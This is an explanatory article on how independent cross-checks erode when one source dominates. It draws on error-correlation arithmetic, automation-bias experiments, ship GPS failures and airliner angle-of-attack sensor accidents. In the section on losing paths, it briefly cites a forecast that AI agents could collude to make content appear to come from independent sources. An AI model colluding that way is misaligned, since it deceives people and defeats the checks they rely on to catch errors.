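# Loss of independent cross-checks when an AI becomes the main source of information

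## What an independent check does

An independent check catches errors in one source of information by comparing it with another source that goes wrong for different reasons. Some hospitals have two doctors read the same X-ray, and many newspaper editors want a second source before they print a serious claim. The second answer takes time and money, and it usually matches the first. It is worth getting because when the two differ, people learn that there is an error before anyone acts on it.

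Independent checking weakens when one source becomes so good, cheap and quick that people turn to it first for nearly everything. AI systems are moving into that position. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes the language models behind today's chatbots as "primary tools for information-seeking" that rival search engines. An AI assistant, a general-purpose system that people ask questions in ordinary language, may well be right more often than the sources it displaces. If so, people who rely on it alone make fewer mistakes but have fewer ways to find the ones that remain. Whether that is a good trade depends on a few quantities that can be related in a short calculation.

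### The basic terms

Between mid-January and early March 2018, oven clocks and clock radios across continental Europe fell almost six minutes behind. These clocks keep time by counting the cycles of the mains supply, which should run at 50 cycles a second. ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), a notice from the association of European grid operators, traced the delay to missing power in Kosovo and Serbia. The shortfall had lowered the average frequency across a linked grid of 25 countries to about 49.996 cycles a second, enough to put these clocks nearly six minutes behind over fifty days. Clocks that run on a quartz crystal were unaffected.

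In this episode, the *ground truth*, meaning what is actually the case regardless of what any source reports, was the real time of day. Two ways of finding something out are *independent paths* if their errors have different causes. A quartz wristwatch gives the owner of an oven clock an independent path to the time, but a clock radio on the same grid does not, even if another company made it and it stands in another room. A *cross-check* is a comparison of two sources to see whether they disagree. Checking the oven clock against the wristwatch would have revealed the delay, while checking it against the clock radio would have shown nothing for seven weeks, even though it feels like the same precaution.

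*Error correlation* measures how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). In those weeks it was close to 1 for the oven clock and the clock radio, and close to 0 for the oven clock and the watch. The mains clocks had a *common-cause failure*, in which one event makes several supposedly separate sources fail together. Nuclear engineers have long worried about this, because a reactor's backup systems provide little protection if one fault can disable them all. *Common Cause Failure Definitions in Various Sources* (Gutierrez, 2017) compares a dozen official definitions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gutierrez's team preferred one based on "a shared root cause". Another definition on the list adds that the chance of such a failure can't be calculated by multiplying the chances of the individual failures.

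The clocks also *failed silently*, giving normal-looking answers and no warning. After a power cut, many oven clocks blink until someone resets them, but in 2018 the displays kept showing ordinary times. ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations Continental European TSOs have restored the situation to normal* (2018) records that grid operators corrected the clocks by holding the average frequency at 50.01 Hz through March. This kind of correction requires a reference clock outside the grid.

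*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other information. For example, a driver who has stopped looking for signs may follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign in plain view. The EU's AI Act names this tendency and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

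### How often two sources are wrong together

The usual argument for a second source is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If one component fails one time in ten and a second fails just as often for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third such component, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give this calculation as the standard argument for redundancy in engineering, then report an experiment with human checkers in which the expected gain did not appear.

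Multiplication gives too low an answer when errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the correction for two AI models with different error rates. If both sources err with the same probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), it becomes:

probability that both err = p² + ρp(1 − p)

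The p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce. To see where the rest comes from, score each source 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. The variance of that score, a measure of how much it varies from question to question, is p(1 − p), and ρ sets how much of this variation the two sources have in common. For two sources that are each wrong 10% of the time:

| Error correlation ρ | Calculation | Both wrong | Share of one source's errors that the other gets right |
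|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 0% |

Each source is as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one, but comparing them catches nine errors in ten in the top row and none in the bottom. Comparison can catch somewhat more errors on questions with more than two possible answers, because two sources may give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models often choose the same wrong answer, so they cannot be relied on to disagree when both are wrong.

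People who work separately can still make the same errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of a million test cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases on which eight failed. Unrelated failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases.

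The same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so collusion does not explain the result. Some came from the same gap in understanding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

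Forty years later Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding systems and obtained 48 working programs. Programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. This cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Partly independent sources can therefore be well worth having, as long as nobody expects them to be as reliable as fully independent ones.

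### Being right and noticing errors

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and the ability to notice errors is the share of wrong answers that are caught in time. An organisation can improve at one while getting worse at the other, and an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka shows both changes in the same people.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a study in which 80 undergraduates carried out simulated flight tasks. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. But on six events the aid gave no alert, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while those with only the gauges missed 0.18. On six others the aid gave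 a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average.

The right answer was on the screen every time, and participants knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not. They even underrated the aid, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. Despite their doubts about the aid, they did not go back to the gauges.

The participants were students in a single laboratory session, busy with a tracking task that demanded constant attention. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to trained staff, but the tendency seems to. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

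### Ten thousand questions

Double data entry, a procedure used in clinical research, is a useful model for working out how much accuracy would make up for a lost check. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines it as two people independently typing the same form into a database and a third person resolving any discrepancies. Suppose the form is replaced with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and two sources each get 5% of them wrong, with unrelated errors.

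Both sources are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 of the 10,000 questions, which is 25. Exactly one is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 of them, which is 950. Since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the sources disagree on those 950 but agree on the 25, so nobody rechecks the 25. If the third person settles 95% of the disagreements correctly, 47.5 of those errors remain. Together with the 25, the procedure leaves about 73 errors.

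A single source that is wrong 1% of the time errs one-fifth as often as either of the other two, but it leaves 100 errors and flags none of them. The pair leaves 73, but requires a second full set of answers and 950 rulings. If the single source erred on fewer than about 0.73% of questions, it would leave fewer errors than the pair with no checking at all, so losing a second source does not always make the answers less accurate.

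The pair's lead also depends on the person in the middle. Someone who settles 90% of disagreements correctly leaves 120 errors in total, and the single source wins. It depends even more on the independence of the two sources:

| Error correlation ρ | Disagreements | Both wrong | Errors left after 95% correct settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 25 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 713 | 144 | 179 |
| 0.5 | 475 | 263 | 286 |
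| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

At a correlation of only 0.06, the pair already makes as many errors as the single source, 100. Real committees of similar sources can score well below their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 AI models scored 84.3% on questions of Colombian law, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

An organisation that acquires the 1% source can keep one of its old 5% sources as a check. Suppose their errors are again unrelated. Both are wrong on only five questions, and they disagree on 590. If 95% of the disagreements are settled correctly, about 35 errors remain, half as many as with the old pair. But the old source is wrong in 495 of the 590 disagreements, so a person who always sides with the new source is right 84% of the time and ends up with the same 100 errors as if the old source had been dropped. Keeping the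 old source reduces errors only if whoever settles the disagreements is right more than 84% of the time, which requires investigating each case.

### What one path cannot reveal about itself

The calculations above assume known error rates. In practice, someone has to measure those rates, and an organisation with a single path to ground truth can't do so because it has nothing to compare its answers with. A source that is silently wrong 1% of the time and one that is silently wrong 10% of the time can produce answers that look alike. A later event, such as a patient returning or a shipment going astray, may reveal errors, but it then serves as a second path to ground truth, as does checking fifty answers by hand.

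Comparing two sources gives only a minimum for their average error rate. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so 950 disagreements in 10,000 questions mean at least 950 errors between them, an average of at least 4.75% each. The true figure in the example is 5%, because both sources were wrong on another 25 questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, the same two sources would disagree only 475 times, and the provable minimum would drop to about 2.4% although neither source had improved. A manager who sees disagreements decline therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether the sources have become more accurate or more alike.

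Real error reports also miss mistakes that two people make in the same way. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes double data entry at four research sites. At one site, comparing the two sets of entries turned up 23,099 errors in 1,505,300 entries. After staff corrected these, the reported error rate was 0%. That rate counts only errors that made the two sets differ, so if both typists misread a smudged digit the same way, the wrong number is still in the database.

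Someone with only one source can still check whether it contradicts itself, though this test is limited. Gorbett and colleagues ask AI models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which the tester can tell without doing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one passes, because its answers are consistent. In an illustration with 100 such pairs, two models both accept the same ten false statements and contradict themselves on six of them. The test can't distinguish the other four from cases where both models are right. Such tests therefore give only a minimum error rate, and they work worst on a source whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

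### Three ways to lose a path

People can stop consulting an independent source even when it is still available. The gauges on Skitka's screens are a clear case, and relying on a second person can reduce checking much as relying on a machine does. Cymek and colleagues had 36 participants monitor an automated process in a simulated chemical plant and check its diagnoses against the raw data. Those who worked alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same ones fully checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. This kind of loss is the easiest to reverse because the raw data are still available.

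A path can also come to draw on the same source as the one it is meant to check. For example, a friend whose restaurant tips once came from eating out may start taking them from the review site that everyone else reads. Similarly, five analysts who ask the same AI assistant a question may provide no more of a check than one analyst. The change is hard to see because the number of apparent sources stays the same, and agreement among them becomes more frequent and more reassuring. Marchal and colleagues foresee AI *monocultures*, in which many people or institutions rely on the same system or very similar ones. They also warn that AI agents could collude to produce content that only "appears to represent multiple independent sources". Both are forecasts about future systems. In the formula, this kind of loss moves ρ towards 1. This can happen while p is falling, so that a record of accuracy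 shows steady progress.

Finally, a path can close for lack of use, without anybody acting foolishly. In five out of six of the 590 disagreements between a strong new source and a weaker old one, the old source is wrong. It also costs money every year and rarely changes a decision, so the organisation will tend to cut it in a budget review. That may be right where the new source errs on few enough questions. But the organisation then loses its means of learning whether the new source is still as good as it was when it cut the old one. To reopen the path, it may have to find equipment it has sold and people who remember how to do the work.

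## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. The ship had two separate systems for finding its position, and the one its officers treated as a backup was working correctly when the ship ran aground. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in unusual detail how people stopped using an independent check that was still available to them.

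### A loose cable

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard, bound for Boston, about 41 hours away. An autopilot kept it on a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver that was accurate to within 100 metres. The backup was a Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from the radio signals of stations on land. Half an hour after departure, the navigator compared the two receivers' positions and found them within about a mile of each other, which was normal for those waters.

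About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna pulled partly out of its connector. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 1:12 pm. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate didn't account for wind or current, and a wind from the east-northeast was pushing the ship sideways. Over the next 33 hours, the ship drifted an average of half a nautical mile an hour, which put it 17 miles west of its route.

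The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions, and a map on the radar screen continued to show the ship on its planned track. As a warning, the receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then displayed the letters SOL and DR in small type for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. They all knew what the letters meant, and they read the ship's coordinates off the same small screen every hour, but all testified that they had not seen the letters.

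### Checks that reused the GPS position

The officers were relying on a different alarm, the one on the autopilot. The GPS signal had often dropped out for a few minutes on earlier voyages, and the autopilot had usually sounded a loud alarm while the map jumped about the screen. This time the map was steady and the alarm was silent, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS.

That alarm sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. Once the cable had come loose, the GPS receiver and the autopilot were both dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so their positions were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, a commentary in a shipping magazine, describes the alarm as comparing a position with its "maternal twin". The alarm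 would also have missed a GPS error that grew by a few metres at a time, because the autopilot restarted its own calculation from the receiver's latest figure each time the two positions agreed.

The captain also required the officer on watch to mark the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. Such a plot is an independent check if the officer works out the position from landmarks, soundings or a second radio system, but on the *Royal Majesty* the officers copied the latitude and longitude from the GPS receiver. The marks fell along the planned route because the autopilot was steering to keep the GPS position on that route. The plot might have exposed a badly programmed route or an autopilot that had stopped following it, but it could not expose a wrong GPS position, because the marks came from the same receiver. Each time the captain came to the bridge, he saw that the chart and the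 screen agreed and was reassured.

### The signs outside the system

In mid-ocean, the Loran-C receiver was the main independent way to determine the ship's position. Many other ways became available in the last few hours, as the ship neared land.

| Sign | What it could have shown | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C receiver | The true position, to within about 500 metres near the US coast | The chief officer testified to two comparisons; the second officer made none |
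| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, due at about 7:20 pm | Whether the ship had reached the lanes | The chief officer mistook another buoy for it |
| Next buoy in the lanes | By its absence, that the ship was elsewhere | The second officer never saw it but told the captain that he had |
| A yellow light at about 8:30 pm, then high red lights | Red lights on Nantucket's radio towers, about 30 miles from the lanes | Lookouts reported them; the second officer did nothing |
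| Fishing boat's radio call at 8:42 pm | A cruise ship about 16 miles west of the lanes | Nobody on the ship acted on it |
| Depth sounder | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Its alarm was still at zero, the harbour setting |
| Radar | Nantucket Island, at the 12-mile range | The second officer had cut the range to 6 miles; the second radar was off |
| Blue and white water ahead, shortly after 10:10 pm | Shoals | A lookout reported it; the ship sailed through it |

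The fishing boat's call was the weakest of these signs. It conveyed no urgency, came amid conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position far from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he had not answered.

The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C is hard to accept. He said it put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position at 5 pm and 6 pm. But by 7:20 pm the ship was probably passing a buoy 15 miles west of the one he expected, so a working Loran-C receiver should have shown a much larger gap, and in the other direction. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the receiver and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

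The first buoy shows how independent evidence can lose its value. At about 6:45 pm, the radar picked up an object when the chief officer expected the buoy, and at the expected bearing and distance. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, one that marked a wreck. The radar echo did not depend on the GPS, but he used the GPS position to decide what the echo was, so it seemed to confirm that position.

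The captain's questions also failed to provide an independent check. He asked the second officer twice whether he had seen the next buoy, and the officer said yes both times. The officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. The captain thought the officer had seen the buoy, but the officer's answers were based on the GPS.

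At about 10:20 pm the ship suddenly veered and heeled over. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at its 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. He then had the GPS and Loran-C positions checked and learned that the GPS position was off by at least 15 miles.

### Why a second source seemed unnecessary

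The NTSB concluded that the officers "may have believed" that GPS had proved reliable enough to make the traditional second source unnecessary. The NTSB worded this cautiously because it was inferring a belief from what the officers said about their habits, but the inference fits the evidence. The chief officer and the second officer both described Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the second officer said he did not use it to verify the GPS.

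They were right that GPS was the better instrument. It was accurate to 100 metres, whereas Loran-C and GPS could differ by up to a mile off Bermuda when both were working. But a check doesn't have to be as accurate as the source it tests. An instrument that is off by half a mile can still expose an error of 17 miles, and a gap that large makes it fairly clear that something is wrong. The check also took little effort, since both receivers were in the chart room and comparing them only required reading two sets of coordinates.

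The officers mistakenly treated a backup as a cross-check. People use a backup only when they know that the main source has failed, so they have no reason to use it when the failure is silent.

### The officers' share and the designers' share

Three watch officers and a captain all missed the fault, which suggests that more than one person's carelessness was to blame. The NTSB still faulted the officers for not monitoring the receiver's status or comparing its positions with Loran-C, and the last two on watch for neglecting ordinary precautions for approaching land. The second officer had also misled his captain. The cruise line shared the blame because its rules told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how, and because it had not bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks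 on the job, mostly while it was working normally.

The grounding was partly due to a misunderstanding between the two companies that designed the equipment. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid whenever it lost the satellites. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not program it to read that mark. Its engineers expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or an unchanging position, not dead-reckoned positions labelled as GPS. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver like this one to signal that it had switched to dead reckoning. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer never connected the alarm.

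The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot read the mark, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that included the mark. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association, which developed the standard, notes that STN Atlas later changed its software and took steps to keep receivers capable of dead reckoning out of its systems. The company's manual had already warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision too.

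Professional Mariner argues that the NTSB concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics", and that the overriding cause was the crew's failure to use all the information they had. That is unfair to the NTSB, which criticised the crew's seamanship at length and named the second officer's inaction as part of the probable cause. But the magazine is right that any one of several routine precautions would have revealed the error. The design explains why the fault went unannounced for a day and a half, but not why an officer ignored lights that should not have been there.

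### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) asked the US Coast Guard to propose new international standards requiring systems like the *Royal Majesty*'s to compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ significantly or a receiver sends invalid data. The NTSB also wanted critical alarms to continue until someone silenced them, and asked the Coast Guard to verify that officers on visiting passenger ships used more than one independent means of finding their ship's position.

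An alarm that compared GPS with Loran-C would have needed a margin wider than 200 metres to avoid sounding constantly off Bermuda. Even with a margin of two miles, a steady drift of half a mile an hour would have set it off after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. The NTSB said only that such an alarm might have prevented the accident. That caution is fair, because someone would still have had to work out which receiver was wrong.

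The NTSB also recommended *failure modes and effects analysis*, a method already common in aerospace, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. Here they would have asked what happens if the antenna cable comes loose. The receiver switches to dead reckoning and marks its data invalid, but the autopilot does not read the mark, and the alarm compares one dead-reckoning position with another. The ship drifts off course even though every component works as its maker intended. The NTSB thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the problem.

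### The near-grounding of the Rosco Poplar

Twenty-seven years later, a different kind of GPS fault nearly grounded another ship. In the early hours of 4 May 2022, the *Rosco Poplar*, a 225-metre bulk carrier, was passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a local pilot on the bridge. It came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, which ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024).

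The ship had three GPS units, but a selector switch passed on only one unit's position at a time. The selected unit supplied both electronic charts, both radars and the transponder that broadcast the ship's position to other vessels and to traffic monitors ashore. That unit began to give a false position some time between 2:18 and 2:35 am, probably because of a faulty antenna. By 3:11 the error had grown to 0.92 nautical miles (1.7 km). No alarm sounded, because the unit still reported that its accuracy was acceptable.

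The people on the bridge did compare sources. The pilot, who had made 1,684 trips through this passage, checked the ship's charts against his own portable unit. The unit could find its position independently, but he had plugged it into the ship's transponder and, without realising it, was looking at the ship's GPS position again. At 3:01 the second mate cross-checked the ship's position using the range and bearing of a lighthouse. This method would have been sound with a radar range and a bearing taken by eye, but the second mate took both figures from the electronic chart, which placed the ship according to the faulty GPS. The check showed the ship on track when it was already about 0.7 miles off. It had the same flaw as the *Royal Majesty*'s hourly plot, but the flaw was harder to recognise because a bearing to a lighthouse looks like an observation of the outside world.

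There was plenty of evidence that the ship was off course. A ship ahead appeared in two places on the radar screen, as an echo and at the position it was broadcasting, and the two were moving apart. The captain watched a flashing light draw closer to the bow, assumed it was not the one on Bond Reef, and didn't ask the pilot about it. A navigation light ahead showed white to ships in safe water and red to those in danger, and by about 2:56 the ship had strayed into the red zone. The pilot noticed the red light at 3:11 and ordered a turn, about a minute before the GPS unit lost its position altogether and set off the first alarms.

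When the correct position came back, the ship seemed to jump nearly a mile sideways, and a grounding alert appeared at the traffic centre ashore. The operator took the alert for a software error and investigated that, so 23 minutes passed before anyone there learned from the ship what had happened. The delay did no harm, since the ship was already moving away from the reef. But it shows that a cross-check can still fail after two sources finally disagree, if the person watching blames the equipment that reported the disagreement.

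### What changed between the two ships

These two cases show which lessons from 1995 had been adopted on one ordinary cargo ship by 2022. They cannot show how often crews catch a bad GPS position or how many groundings GPS has prevented, because investigators study voyages that go wrong.

The written rules had improved a good deal. The *Rosco Poplar*'s procedures called for checks by radar and by eye at least every half hour in waters like these. The pilot's employer required its pilots to set up their portable units with an independent position source, though its training did not explain the settings. The equipment had improved too. According to the ATSB, most modern electronic charts can take positions from several receivers and sound an alarm when they differ, as the NTSB had asked.

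The wiring of the *Rosco Poplar*, built in 2008, made no use of this, yet it complied with the international standards. The standards required backup arrangements, and the ship's three GPS units and two electronic charts may well have met that requirement, but one faulty GPS unit still misled every display. The unit presented its wrong position as a good one, so it would not have helped if the instruments had read a receiver's invalid-data mark, which STN Atlas had failed to make its own equipment do. Only comparing the position with another source could have revealed the fault. Technicians later rewired the bridge so that different instruments could use different GPS units.

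The managers of the reef's traffic service had meanwhile adopted the reasoning that the NTSB suspected among the *Royal Majesty*'s officers. In 2015 they decided to close four of their five radar stations on the grounds that ships' transponders had proved reliable enough. The closures made no difference on the night of the *Rosco Poplar* incident, because the nearest station was too far from Bond Reef to have detected the ship. But a transponder broadcasts whatever position the ship's own GPS supplies, so radar can reveal a GPS error that the transponder would repeat.

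Checks on the pilots had also stopped providing much information. In Australia, experienced pilots ride along with their colleagues and assess them, partly on whether they use radar and visual marks as well as GPS. The ATSB reviewed 490 of these assessments from 2017 to 2023 and found that no pilot had received an unsatisfactory mark on any item. Twelve of the 30 assessors had never recorded a deficiency, while two who did 8% of the assessments recorded 58% of the deficiencies. The ATSB concluded that the results depended mainly on who did the assessing, though it did not count this among the causes of the near miss.

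The rewired *Rosco Poplar* is better protected against a single bad antenna, but its GPS units still depend on the same satellites, so deliberate interference with the signals could make them all wrong at once. The United States has since shut down Loran-C, the separate system that had the *Royal Majesty*'s position right.

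## Aircraft sensors and second pilots

A wing's *angle of attack* is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit, beyond which the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the plane stalls. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the outside of the fuselage that swing to line up with the airflow. The Boeing 737 MAX has two of these sensors and the Airbus A320 has three, and software in both planes uses their readings to move the controls. Wrong readings contributed to fatal crashes of both types. On the 737 MAX, the software acted on one faulty sensor and ignored a good one. On an A320 that crashed off France in 2008, the software ignored the good sensor and relied on two faulty ones that agreed with each other.

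### One sensor out of two

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. The engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow in tight turns and near a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the small wing at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), lists MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the plane.

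Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's replacement left sensor, and nobody had noticed. According to flight data in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 people aboard after its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one.

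Gaps of 20 and 59 degrees are easy to detect, and Boeing had designed an alert that shows the words AOA DISAGREE on both pilots' displays when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every 737 MAX, but because of the display software, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

The alert could not have stopped MCAS, which did not use it, but it might have helped mechanics on the ground. The Lion Air plane had shown the same 20-degree gap on its previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to their destination. After landing, the captain reported alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light for another system, all of which were side effects of the bad sensor. An alert that named the sensors would have given the mechanics a better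 idea of where to look.

### Pilots as the check on MCAS

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and correct an MCAS failure. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, for events that must be rare and might reduce control of the plane or add to the crew's work. To test the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail surface as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and watched the nose drop.

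Boeing's simulator test reproduced the nose-down movement without simulating a cause, so the pilots saw nothing else. A false sensor reading has many other effects. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and respond at once. This was consistent with FAA guidance, but the test left out most of what made the problem hard to recognise. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess it again in the simulator and kept the same rating.

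The NTSB compared the three flights with a bad sensor and found that each crew responded differently and none matched the assumption. The crew that landed safely needed several rounds of trimming to work out what was happening. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but by then the nose was so heavy that they had to keep pulling on the column. Power to the trim seems to have come back about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

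After the Lion Air crash, the FAA was reassured by the crew that had survived the same failure. It concluded that an average crew with no warning could diagnose and handle it, and it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. One success in two flights was weak evidence for that conclusion, and the Ethiopian plane crashed four months later.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's engineering assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification met the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant model had crashed twice in under five months.

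### What the redesigned software compares

The 737 MAX returned to service after November 2020 with software that reads both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the software does not select one. Disabling MCAS is an option because pilots can fly the plane without it. Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees because two working sensors on opposite sides of a fuselage can briefly differ by several degrees.

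When the sensors differ by less than that, the software uses the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. Including the previous result smooths out readings that flicker up and down, but it adds no independent evidence about the angle because it doesn't come from a third sensor. An error small enough to pass both tests could still trigger MCAS, so Boeing also limited it to one push each time the angle rises and made that push weak enough for pilots to overcome with the column alone.

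The software makes an exception for failures that the plane's electronics can detect. If a sensor's wiring breaks, the electronics mark its data as invalid, and MCAS keeps working from the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, unrelated sensor failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That reasoning holds only if the two failures are unrelated.

Boeing also added a comparison between the plane's two flight control computers. Each computer recalculates the other's trim commands and can shut them off if the results differ for a total of one second. Before the comparison, the standby computer switches to the same input data as the computer in charge. Boeing aligned the two calculations more closely because differences in input data had set off a warning light during test flights when nothing was broken. The comparison can therefore expose a faulty computer,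 but a wrong sensor reading would lead both computers to the same wrong command. The separate comparison of the sensors covers that case, unless both sensors are wrong by a similar amount.

### Two wrong sensors against one right one

Two sensors on the same aircraft can fail together, as they did on an A320 on 27 November 2008. XL Airways Germany was about to return the plane to its owner, Air New Zealand, and it took off from Perpignan in southern France for a check of its systems. According to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by France's air accident investigators, two of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving at about 32,000 feet. The crew lost control while checking the software meant to prevent a stall, and all seven people aboard died.

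The blockage occurred because workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days earlier without covering the sensors, according to Albright (2016), who reproduces the investigators' findings. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at altitude. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, within about two minutes of each other. Both values were normal for cruising, and the crew received no warning of the fault.

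Sensor 3 still worked, but the plane's computers use a voting mechanism that can reject a source that differs from the other two. "This vote is not apparent for the pilots", according to the BEA's report, which a pilot quoted in the online discussion *Airbus crash/training flight* (BEagle, Whiskey Papa and NigelOnDraft, 2010).

Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), describe the rule in more detail in a report on a similar plane. The flight control computers average the three readings and reject any unit whose reading is too far from the average. As long as units 1 and 2 are accepted, the computers use only those two in later calculations. Sensor 3 therefore had no influence on the stall protection at Perpignan, whether or not the computers had rejected it.

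The rule works against the correct sensor when the other two are frozen at similar values. Suppose the plane slows until its true angle of attack is 14 degrees. The readings are then 4.2, 3.8 and 14, and their average is 7.3. The two frozen sensors are 3.1 and 3.5 degrees from the average, while the correct one is 6.7 degrees away. When two of three readings are nearly equal, the third is always about twice as far from the average as either of them, so any threshold that rejects just one will reject the third.

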